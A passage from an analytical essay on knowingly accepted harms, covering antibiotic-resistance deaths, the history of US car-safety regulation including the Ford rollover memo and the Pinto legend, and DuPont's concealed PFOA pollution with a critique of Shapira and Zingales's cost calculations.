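Researchers count deaths from resistance in two ways. A death is "attributable" to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the drugs worked against it. It is "associated" with resistance if a resistant infection contributed to it, even if a treatable infection might also have killed the patient. The Global Burden of Disease project, which compiles worldwide health statistics, estimated 1.14 million attributable and 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021. It projects that by 2050 there will be 1.91 million attributable deaths (range 1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million associated deaths a year.

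Orsini and colleagues repeat the claim that resistance could become the world's leading cause of death by 2050. That goes well beyond these projections, since heart disease already kills about nine million people a year. However, deaths from resistance may be undercounted in poorer countries, which often lack the laboratories to identify resistant infections. Jamrozik and Heriot cite a 2016 estimate that resistant blood infections kill more than 200,000 newborns a year, mostly in those countries, and they think the global total misses many of these deaths.

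These figures cover resistance from every source, and there is no reliable estimate of the share that comes from farms. They also leave out the lives that antibiotics save, so they are not evidence that doctors were wrong to accept the risk in the 1940s.

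## Car crashes: a known yearly death toll and the price of reducing it

Police and coroners record road deaths, and a country's total usually changes by less than a tenth from one year to the next, so these deaths are much easier to forecast than those caused by giving antibiotics to healthy farm animals. By the early 1920s, any American who read a newspaper could have predicted that cars would kill many thousands of people in the coming year. The arguments since then have been about whose fault the deaths are and how much to spend on preventing them.

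### The toll of the 1920s

The historian Peter Norton estimates in *Street Rivals* (2007) that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. In the 99% Invisible radio documentary *The Modern Moloch*, Norton puts the 1923 toll at 17,000 to 18,000, and the reporter says half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under sixteen.

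People did not regard these deaths as normal. City safety campaigns paraded cars dressed as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. Most people blamed speed. They saw the street as a public space and held a driver who went faster than a horse responsible for whatever happened. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, though the police could hardly enforce it.

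One proposed remedy was a governor, a device that stops a car from going above a set speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The motor trade paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Three years later, two-thirds of the police chiefs who answered a survey still wanted governors, though on average they suggested a limit of about 35 miles an hour.

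The Cincinnati vote comes close to a public decision to accept road deaths. But voters rejected only one drastic remedy, which would have removed much of the reason for buying a car, and the children most at risk could not vote.

### How pedestrians got the blame

The vote frightened the car industry, which realised it would have to change what people thought a street was for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned his colleagues in 1920 that bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted to persuade people that streets were for vehicles, so that pedestrians would be responsible for their own safety.

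Motor clubs and safety campaigners used ridicule to spread the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking, and in a New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown. In 1925, Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted pedestrians to crosswalks on downtown streets. The code was drafted for a commission dominated by car interests. Police whistled at offenders so that everyone would look at them. Other cities copied the code.

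The manufacturers' trade association also set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms, and the association worked out who was to blame and sent the papers its statistics. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the car maker in charge of the scheme, was saying that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected this was "a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings".

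Norton shows clearly what the industry wanted, and the timing is consistent with its campaign having an effect, since five large newspapers used the word about as often in 1924 as in all the years before 1923 combined. It is harder to show how much the campaign achieved. Pedestrians also gave up the street because cars could kill them there, and would have taught their children to stay on the pavement whatever the newspapers printed.

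Safety experts came to blame crashes mainly on careless people and badly built roads. For the next thirty years, few of them asked what happened to people inside a car after it hit something.

### What crash research found

Hugh De Haven, an American, was training as a pilot in Canada in 1917 when he survived a mid-air collision. He suffered severe internal injuries, which he blamed on his seat belt buckle. He later studied people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and published the results in 1942. One woman fell 144 feet onto a metal ventilator box, which crumpled under her. She broke bones but stayed conscious.

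The average force on a falling body, as a multiple of its weight, is roughly the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. If the ventilator gave way by a foot and a half, the woman experienced about 96 times the force of gravity. De Haven concluded that people could briefly withstand up to 200 times gravity if the force was spread over the body, and that better design could therefore save lives in aircraft and cars.

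The same calculation works for a car that hits a wall at 30 miles an hour. If a driver's belt lets him slow down over two feet as the front of the car crumples, he decelerates at about 15 times gravity. An unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 miles an hour until he hits the steering column or the dashboard. If his head stops in one inch, it decelerates at about 360 times gravity. Engineers call this impact the second collision, and its severity depends on the inside of the car as well as on the driver's mistake.

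De Haven's group at Cornell University began collecting police and medical reports on car crashes in the early 1950s. The main causes of injury included the rigid steering column, which could spear the driver's chest, and the hard dashboard in front of the passenger. Doors often burst open, and people thrown out were about five times as likely to die as those who stayed inside. In December 1954 John Stapp, an air force doctor, rode a rocket sled that slowed from over 600 miles an hour to a stop in little more than a second. His harness held him in place, and he survived a deceleration of more than 40 times gravity.

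By 1955, car makers had good evidence that they could prevent many deaths without improving anyone's driving. Ford and Chrysler helped pay for the Cornell research. Manufacturers strengthened their door latches from about 1956, but most American cars kept rigid steering columns until the 1967 models.

### Ford's safety package

Ford advertised safety as a selling point of its 1956 models. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division and later became defence secretary, made stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub standard. Buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and industry people joked that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Executives cited the episode for years as proof that "safety doesn't sell".

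The figures do not support this. About one Ford buyer in seven ordered belts and more than two in five ordered the padding, which Ford described as an unusually fast start for new options. The whole industry sold fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, a record year. Ford's output fell by about 3 per cent, less than Chevrolet's fall of about 8 per cent. Chevrolet had also led in 1955, when neither company was advertising safety.

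Still, most buyers did not choose belts, and many who bought them did not wear them, so a manager could honestly have believed that customers would not pay for safety. But a collapsible steering column, unlike a belt, would have protected drivers without their having to use it or even know it was there.

### Nader and the 1966 law

Ralph Nader, a lawyer, brought the crash research to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (November 1965). He argued that manufacturers knew how to make the second collision less deadly and had resisted doing so. The book became a best-seller after General Motors hired private detectives to investigate his life and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee.

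Its most famous chapter, about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small car with its engine at the back, was the weakest part of the case. A government study in 1972 found that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars. His chapter on the second collision, which relied on work by De Haven's group and others, was much sounder.

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966 without a vote against it. The act let federal officials set safety standards for new cars, and the agency responsible became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970. The first standards, for cars made from January 1968, required seat belts, padded interiors, stronger doors and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so designs don't need approval before they go on sale, but NHTSA can test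 cars and order recalls.

It is hard to tell from the trend in deaths whether the law worked, because the death rate fell by about 3 per cent a year both before and after it. The United States had about 22 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1923, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.2 in 2024. Roads, medical care and drivers' habits were also changing throughout.

Comparisons of similar cars with and without a particular feature are more informative. NHTSA found that collapsible steering columns reduced drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes by about 12 per cent. In 2015 it estimated that safety features had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. The columns accounted for about 80,000 of these and seat belts for more than half. Most of the benefit from belts came after 1984, when states began requiring people to wear them. Some of the features in the total did not result from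 the 1966 law, because carmakers had adopted them voluntarily.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. He concluded that the standards had saved people in cars but caused more pedestrian deaths, with no overall gain. Later studies have mostly found that this effect occurs in some settings but is far too small to cancel the benefit. Still, the first standards did almost nothing to protect people outside the car.

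### Ford's calculation

NHTSA proposed in the early 1970s that cars should not leak much fuel after rolling over. In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, compared the costs and benefits of meeting that requirement. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) printed their figures:

| Item | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
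| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars to modify | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to modify | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| All costs | | | $137.5 million |

The costs were almost three times the benefits, so on these figures the change was not worth making. The result depends mostly on the $200,000 value assigned to each life. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would equal the costs if each life were valued at about $689,000.

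Viscusi (2015) writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that Ford based the $200,000 figure on what courts typically awarded the families of people who had died. But a 1972 NHTSA study put the cost of a road death at $200,725, according to a table reprinted in Mother Jones' *What's Your Life Worth?*, so the regulator is the more likely source. About 86 per cent of NHTSA's figure was the victim's lost future production. Another $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering, and the magazine could not find anyone at NHTSA or Ford who could explain that amount.

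Viscusi's main criticism holds wherever the figure came from. Lost production measures what other people lose when someone dies, but leaves out what staying alive was worth to that person.

### The Pinto legend

Most people know the memo as a calculation about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where another car could crush it. In the usual story, Ford calculated that paying damages to the families of burned Pinto drivers would cost less than an $11 repair. The story began with Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which said Ford waited eight years to fix the car because its analysis showed that doing so sooner "wasn't profitable".

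The law professor Gary Schwartz rebutted this account in his 1991 article "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo covered American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear impacts and did not mention the cost of lawsuits. Ford had written it for the regulators, who themselves assigned a monetary value to life. The memo's figures support Schwartz. They cover 12.5 million vehicles, about a year's sales for the whole American industry, whereas Mother Jones counted just over two million Pintos on the road. The legend persists, however. Viscusi explains that the memo was about rollovers, yet he titles his table of its figures "Benefit-Cost Calculations for the Ford Pinto".

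In 1972 another car hit a stopped Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, her thirteen-year-old passenger, was severely burned. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court found that Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger and that the company could have reduced it cheaply.

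A less famous Ford document is better evidence of knowing acceptance because it concerned Ford's own cars and profits. A Georgia court quoted it in a case about a passenger who burned to death in another model, the Mustang II. The document recommended delaying fuel-system improvements on all affected cars until 1976 to save $20.9 million in design costs.

The Pinto was not an unusually deadly car overall. Schwartz's figures, reproduced in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), put its total death rate 8.7 per cent below the small-car average in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below in 1976. Its rate of fatal accidents involving fire was also close to average. A separate Ford analysis, which Schwartz thought hard to interpret, put its rate of deaths in rear-impact fires about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Mother Jones had claimed at least 500 burn deaths, but NHTSA's investigation found 27.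 In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats to fit a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield for the tank.

### The value of a statistical life

Regulators now use a different method, based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose that each of 10,000 drivers would pay $900 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death. That amount is called the value of a statistical life, though it doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Economists usually estimate it from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

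The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote, and now uses more than $13 million. In 1973 dollars, $9.1 million is roughly $1.75 million. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths in Ford's memo would be worth about $315 million, more than twice the cost of the repairs, which would reverse the memo's conclusion.

Ford can't fairly be blamed for not knowing this in 1973, because economists were only beginning to make such estimates. One of the first, by Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, valued a life at about $200,000 in 1967 prices, or roughly $270,000 in 1973 prices. Ford would still have rejected the change using that figure. The estimate was probably low because they studied very dangerous jobs, which tend to attract people who mind danger less. The benefits in the memo were also uncertain. NHTSA adopted the rollover test anyway, and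 later found that its fuel-system standard had reduced fires in car crashes but had no measurable effect on deaths. Crash records rarely show whether the fire or the impact killed someone, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

Statistical victims are people who will be harmed in predictable numbers but can't be identified in advance. Before a car goes on sale, all its victims are statistical. By the time of a trial, one of them has been identified, and the jury compares that person's life with an $11 part. Viscusi quotes the judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that an injured passenger comes to court as "a person, not a probability". The jury doesn't see the millions of cars that would have needed the part but never caught fire. This is a form of hindsight bias, but it also corrects an opposite mistake, since a company that thinks only about statistical victims can easily undervalue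 them.

Viscusi thinks that juries have taught car makers not to write such analyses. General Motors discouraged its staff from using blunt language about safety. For years it classed a faulty ignition switch as a "convenience" problem, though the fault could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. A recall would have cost about $100 million. At the official value of a life, preventing the 13 deaths that the company at first acknowledged would have been worth $118 million, and preventing the 50 deaths for which claims had been accepted by January 2015 would have been worth $455 million. The largest fine that NHTSA could impose was $35 million. Viscusi admits that his calculation uses hindsight, and he has no direct proof that fear of lawsuits caused the silence at General Motors.

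Leaving lives unpriced in a comparison with money costs can amount to valuing them at zero, even though pricing a life can sound callous. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths prevented by cutting fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Its analyses still give the costs to industry in dollars.

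### Airbags and children

Regulators accepted a foreseen harm from airbags to prevent a larger one. An airbag has to fill in a few hundredths of a second, before the driver reaches the steering wheel. American rules also required it to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt, so manufacturers made it inflate with great force. Anyone very close to it when it opened could be badly hurt.

Researchers knew early on that airbags could kill children. In 1974 a Swedish team published tests in which airbags inflated against anaesthetised pigs, used in place of a child standing near the dashboard, and several of the pigs died. Car makers raised the problem with NHTSA, and in 1979 congressional auditors reported that it was still unresolved. In 1984 the Department of Transportation required automatic protection for people in the front seats, either airbags or self-fastening belts. It acknowledged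 the danger to people sitting too close, but expected manufacturers to solve it through better design. In 1991 Congress required all new cars to have airbags on both sides of the front seat by the 1998 model year.

A passenger airbag first killed a child in the United States in 1993. By 2008 airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived otherwise. Most of the victims were children or babies, and most of the children were not wearing a belt or were in the wrong kind of seat. After 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers use less forceful bags, and parents learned to put children in the back. Such deaths then became very rare.

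NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, or more than 170 for each person they killed. On those numbers, requiring them was clearly right. But the people they saved were nearly all adults, and many of those they killed were children whose parents had not been told clearly enough about the danger. Weaker bags and prominent warnings were possible from the start. The government also overestimated the benefit, forecasting in 1977 that automatic restraints would save 9,000 lives a year. Airbags have never saved much more than a third of that, partly because far more people now wear belts.

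### Calabresi's gift

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a judge, used to ask his students about a bargain with an evil deity. In the version from his 1985 book, which appears in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), the deity offers society any gift it wants, except one that saves lives. In return, he will choose a thousand young people at random every year, and they will die horribly. Almost all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

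One reply is that drivers share the risk. They choose to drive, they get the benefit, and each endangers the others about as much as they endanger him. This argument works reasonably well for two motorists who collide, but badly for pedestrians, who hardly endanger drivers at all. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people should have to pay compensation when they impose a risk on others that those others do not impose on them. By that standard, a child playing in a Cincinnati street in 1923 had a stronger claim to compensation than any driver.

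People also reply that the benefits are enormous. Cars take people to work and to hospital, and lorries bring food to people who never drive. Calabresi meant to exclude part of this reply by stipulating that the gift must not save lives, though he later drops that condition. The reply applies partly to pedestrians, since they receive some of these benefits. But it supports having cars, not any particular speed or design. The deity demands a fixed number of lives, whereas collapsible steering columns and seat belts showed that people could keep cars with fewer deaths.

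The third reply, which applies to pedestrians as much as to anyone, is that nobody knows who the victims will be when society makes the choice. That explains why people accept road deaths more easily than human sacrifice, but it doesn't justify the deaths, and the deity's victims are also unknown until he picks them. For people who cannot or do not drive, the best remaining argument is that they also benefit from living in a society with cars. That argument is respectable, but it means drivers and manufacturers have a duty to make the risk as small as they reasonably can.

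American regulators have been slow to act on that duty. The number of pedestrians killed by cars in the United States rose 78 per cent, from 4,109 in 2009 to 7,314 in 2023, while deaths among people inside cars rose much less. Larger vehicles with high bonnets are one likely reason, though researchers also point to distracted drivers and fast, badly lit roads.

NHTSA's early estimate is that about 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025, down from about 39,300 in 2024. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed 1.19 million people worldwide in 2021, more than a fifth of them pedestrians. Crashes are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. Nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, which have only about 60 per cent of the world's vehicles.

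## PFOA: a company's own calculation

For about fifty years, hardly anyone outside DuPont and its supplier knew that DuPont's Washington Works, a chemical plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia, was releasing a chemical called PFOA, or that it was in the local tap water. Lawyers later made DuPont hand over thousands of internal documents, which show in some detail what its staff knew and when.

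PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a chain of eight carbon atoms, so DuPont called it C-8. It works rather like a soap, and from 1951 DuPont used it to stabilise the reaction that makes Teflon, the non-stick coating. Most of the carbon atoms are bonded to fluorine, and these bonds are so strong that PFOA does not break down in soil or water. The body gets rid of it very slowly, so small amounts in drinking water build up in the blood.

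In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, published in 2026, the law professor Shapira and the economist Zingales try to work out whether DuPont's PFOA pollution was profitable. They describe three ways the chemical got from the plant into tap water. DuPont poured it into the river, buried it in landfills from which it seeped into wells, and sent it up chimneys. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds.

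### What DuPont knew by 1984

In the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By 1970 DuPont's scientists considered the chemical highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, a possible sign of liver damage. A year later a DuPont laboratory reported that PFOA damaged rats' eyes and killed dogs.

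3M, which supplied the PFOA, told DuPont in March 1981 that the chemical had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of the jobs that exposed them to it and monitored seven workers' pregnancies. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes or nostrils. About 3 per cent of all babies have a major birth defect, so the probability of two or more in seven by chance is less than 2 per cent. Seven babies are too few to prove that PFOA caused the defects, but the results were a strong reason to investigate further.

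Shapira and Zingales do not mention the more reassuring results that followed. McKusick reported in a February 1982 DuPont memo, *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)*, that a 3M pathologist had described two new studies, one in rats and one in rabbits, and that neither had found birth defects.

In 1984 DuPont sent employees to collect tap water quietly from their own homes and from public places. By 21 May the company knew that PFOA was in the water supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. According to EWG's *DuPont Hid Teflon Pollution For Decades*, DuPont went on testing until at least 1989 without telling residents, the water utility or state regulators. (EWG, the Environmental Working Group, is an American campaign organisation.)

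### The meeting of 22 May 1984

The next day, at least eleven DuPont officials, by EWG's count, met at the company's headquarters in Delaware. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but cut emissions, or carry on as before.

*C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), one manager's write-up of the discussion, records that the officials agreed PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". They also agreed that the deciding issue was corporate image and liability. DuPont was already liable for 32 years of operation, so they considered only the extra liability from doing nothing.

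Engineers had priced an incinerator for the dryer exhaust at about $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Schmid wrote that none of the options was attractive to the business that made Teflon powder, and that the options could threaten its future, although the costs were small for DuPont as a whole. He expected the legal and medical departments to demand total elimination of the emissions, since they had "no incentive to take any other position". He thought DuPont would eventually eliminate all its emissions in a way that did not "economically penalize the business".

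That forecast was wrong. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont more than doubled production and did not invest in cutting emissions. They treat the meeting as the moment when DuPont chose to pollute, but Schmid recorded no decision. The company may instead have ended up polluting because it put off the decision.

The officials knew in 1984 that PFOA was toxic to animals, stayed in the blood and had reached the public, but nobody had told them how many people it might make ill. The evidence that DuPont knowingly accepted the harm is stronger for the years that followed. In 1986, 3M warned DuPont to burn its PFOA waste or send it to a commercial landfill, and DuPont did neither. In 1988, DuPont learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals. It later set its own limit for drinking water at 1 part per billion, found higher levels near the plant, and worked on raising the limit instead of telling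 anyone.

### The lawsuits and the health study

In the mid-1990s a farming family called the Tennants lost their cattle, which had been drinking from a creek beside a DuPont landfill. They hired Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he found a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of DuPont's documents. A class action followed on behalf of some 70,000 people in six water districts.

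To settle that case, DuPont agreed to let an independent panel of scientists decide whether PFOA had harmed people. Bilott's team used $70 million of the award to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 took part. In 2012 the panel reported probable links with six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans.

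About 3,500 people with one of the six conditions brought their own claims against DuPont. Juries in the first few trials awarded between $1.6 million and $12.5 million each, and in February 2017 the company settled all the cases for $670.7 million. It had stopped using PFOA by 2013.

### What the pollution was worth to DuPont

Shapira and Zingales imagine a manager in 1984 who cares only about shareholders and correctly foresees what DuPont would have to pay if it were caught. This manager leaves out the incinerator as long as

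*A* > *p* × (*L* + *R*)

where *A* is the cost of the incinerator, *p* is the chance that DuPont is caught and punished, *L* is what it would then pay in fines and settlements, and *R* is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation. They first set *R* to zero.

They put *A* at $18.8 million in 1984 money, discounting the running costs at 5.6 per cent a year after inflation. That is roughly the cost of running the incinerator for ever. Running it only until 2013 would have cost about $15 million.

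To find *L*, they discount each payment at 9.8 per cent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. Their figures give these results:

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Class action settlement | 2005 | $107 million | $15.0 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | $49.1 million |
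| Federal penalty for unreported risks | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Settlement of 3,500 claims | 2017 | $670 million | $30.6 million |
| Total | | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives 19 per cent, so the incinerator was worth buying only if the manager thought the chance of punishment was higher than that.

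They also say several times that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 equals $100 million in 1984. At their own interest rate, it equals only about $46 million. The total is higher because two-thirds of it comes from payments DuPont made in 2005. The largest of those payments is also doubtful, since the settlement capped DuPont's bill for medical monitoring at $235 million. Using that cap raises the threshold to about 23 per cent.

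Changing one assumption at a time shows what might have made the incinerator worth buying:

| Assumption | Chance of punishment above which the incinerator pays |
|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales's figures | 19% |
| Payments twice as large | 9% |
| Every payment ten years earlier | 7% |
| Every payment twenty years earlier | 3% |
| Every payment due in 1984 | 2% |
| Interest rate of 13.5% | 27% |
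| Incinerator avoids only half the payments | 38% |

(For payments twenty years earlier, Shapira and Zingales give a value of $746 million, but at their interest rate it should be about $650 million.) The 13.5 per cent is the rate they report on ten-year government debt in May 1984, which is arguably a better guide for payments decades away. Later settlements make little difference. In 2023 DuPont and two companies split off from it agreed to pay American water suppliers $1.185 billion over PFOA and related chemicals. Discounted to 1984, that is about $31 million, which lowers the threshold to 15 per cent.

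A manager who was sure of being caught would have bought the incinerator, because its $19 million cost was far less than the $100 million bill for polluting, even with payments up to 33 years away. Polluting became profitable only when the delay was combined with a moderate chance of not being caught.

Liability could never have persuaded this manager to stop using PFOA altogether. Shapira and Zingales value the profits at stake at about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars, eleven times the eventual sanctions. They cite Schmid's memo for profits of $100 million to $200 million a year, but neither the memo's text nor its charts appear to contain that figure. The 19 per cent threshold does not depend on that figure.

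### What it cost the neighbours

Shapira and Zingales estimate the external cost at $369 million in 1984 dollars. They add up the extra cases of disease expected each year among 70,000 exposed people, including 21 of kidney cancer, 140 of thyroid disease and about one of testicular cancer. They then count the cost of treatment and value each death at $3.6 million. They leave out reduced quality of life, illness after 2013, environmental damage and harm to people living farther away.

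Part of this estimate is probably too high, although they call it ultraconservative. They assume that kidney cancer normally affects 3 people in 10,000 each year, but the usual American rate is below 2. They also assume that PFOA doubled the risk for everyone in the area, although some people's water was much cleaner than others'. Kidney cancer causes nearly all the estimated deaths, so correcting these assumptions could cut the total by half or more.

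The incinerator would still have been worth far more to society than it cost. It would have treated only the dryer exhaust, and DuPont released about as much PFOA into the river as into the air. But on their figures, it had to prevent only about 5 per cent of the harm to justify its cost, or about 10 per cent if the true harm was half as large.

### Why the threat of punishment failed

DuPont made sure that the victims of PFOA heard little about it, because people can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down about PFOA. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The company numbered the copies of a 1994 memo about PFOA so that it could collect and shred them.

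Regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, let chemicals already in use stay on the market unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. The EPA therefore had the burden of proof but almost no data, and manufacturers had to report only the risks they judged substantial. In 1991 the EPA offered companies a temporary amnesty for late reports and received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

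DuPont did not report the birth defects of 1981 or the tap water results of 1984. In 2003 EWG asked the EPA to investigate both omissions, and the resulting case led to the $16.5 million penalty in 2005. State regulators were close to the company. The West Virginia official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

The local press relied on DuPont for advertising, and people who complained said that no local reporter would cover the story. Neighbours shunned the Tennants at church. National newspapers reported on it only after lawyers had published the documents, and by then most of the people responsible had gone. Of DuPont's 29 directors in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, and Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other ten to PFOA. One of the 29, Richard Heckert, later ran DuPont when it gave up CFCs,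 and his obituary in the *Wall Street Journal* praised him for that.

### Whether profit was the reason

No document shows that DuPont compared the incinerator with the expected cost of lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales did that calculation themselves, and they admit that they cannot confirm what chance of punishment the managers had in mind. They argue that it was almost certainly below 19 per cent, because DuPont's punishment took four unlikely events:

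- a skilled industry lawyer took the farmers' side;
- DuPont's staff wrote candid emails, not realising that lawyers could later search them;
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill;
- Bilott's team spent the settlement on a huge health study.

Four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6 per cent of the time.

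This argument is weaker than it looks. Multiplying the odds of each step makes almost any history seem improbable, and it ignores the other ways DuPont could have been caught. In 2000, for example, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA, after one of its employees took concerns to the regulator. Some of the four events also mainly affected how much DuPont paid. The amnesty of 1991 is better evidence, since it suggests that companies often kept quiet about risks and got away with it.

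It is also unclear how large a bill the managers expected. Shapira and Zingales rely on a description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", which they date to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the description is weak evidence of what anyone expected in 1984. Schmid's memo does show that the officials were worried about liability, but he gave no amount.

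The officials may also have believed the exposure was harmless. The charts attached to Schmid's memo describe PFOA as "moderately toxic" and state that it causes neither cancer nor birth defects. Their history of the chemical includes the 1981 rat study and the later negative results, but not the two babies. Shapira and Zingales say the memo omitted key details and that DuPont kept damaging information in separate parts of the company. That may excuse some of the people at the meeting, but not the company, which already had the missing facts and later refused to pay for more research.

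Cost clearly mattered, because Schmid said so, but he described a threat to one business unit and called the cost to DuPont small. A product manager with a budget to meet could have resisted the incinerator without thinking about shareholders or lawsuits thirty years away. Shapira and Zingales show convincingly that the law gave DuPont little financial reason to stop polluting, but not that its managers polluted because they had worked this out.

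### Faster and more likely punishment

The abstract of an earlier draft of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* already included the argument about delay. In the 2026 version, Shapira and Zingales turn it into a detailed set of reforms. They also report that other researchers have since tested and supported some of their ideas, including that local newspapers help restrain companies.

They doubt that heavier fines alone would work, because a company facing a larger fine has more reason to hide the evidence. They want a levy on secret settlements, which keep other victims from learning about a danger. They also want to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as American law already does for fraud against the government. No DuPont employee came forward as the 3M employee did, and one later said he had kept quiet because his pay supported his family.

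They propose that courts discourage delay by adding compound interest to damages. This would remove much of the benefit of dragging out a lawsuit, but it would help less with slow diseases, because interest would normally start when a victim's claim arises, and a cancer may appear decades after the decision that caused it.

Shapira and Zingales's most ambitious proposal is to reverse the burden of proof for chemicals that do not break down. A company that discovered that a product already on sale does not break down would have to halt production until scientists had studied its effects. DuPont knew by the end of the 1970s that PFOA persisted, so the rule would have applied before the 1984 meeting and would not have relied on anyone's estimate of the odds of being caught. But they acknowledge that Europe's more cautious rules have not yet controlled these chemicals effectively, partly because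 the industry lobbies against restrictions.

### Limits on PFOA today

In April 2024 the EPA limited PFOA in American drinking water to 4 parts per trillion, 250 times stricter than DuPont's old guideline of 1 part per billion. Water suppliers have until 2029 to comply. The EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (May 2026) would keep the limit but let suppliers apply for two more years. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said PFOA had "well-documented health impacts", according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*.

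Industry groups and water utilities are challenging the 2024 rule in a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 September 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. In August, judges upheld the EPA's separate decision to list PFOA as a hazardous substance, which makes it easier to sue polluters for cleanup costs (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*).

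The EPA also proposed in May 2026 to remove the limits on several related chemicals, including GenX, DuPont's substitute for PFOA. GenX is supposed to persist less in the body, but scientists have not settled what it does to people over the long term. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026, so the GenX limit of 10 parts per trillion remained in the regulations.

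## Carbon dioxide: forecasts whose accuracy has been measured

The prediction that burning coal would warm the Earth has been in print since 1896, whereas DuPont's neighbours had no way of knowing that PFOA was in their water. Scientists later forecast how far the temperature would rise by a given date, and measurements have since shown how accurate those forecasts were. Some of the most accurate came from inside the oil company Exxon, whose executives spent years telling the public that such forecasts were worthless. The American government had much the same forecasts, and its advisers openly recommended waiting.

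### The warnings from 1896 to 1979

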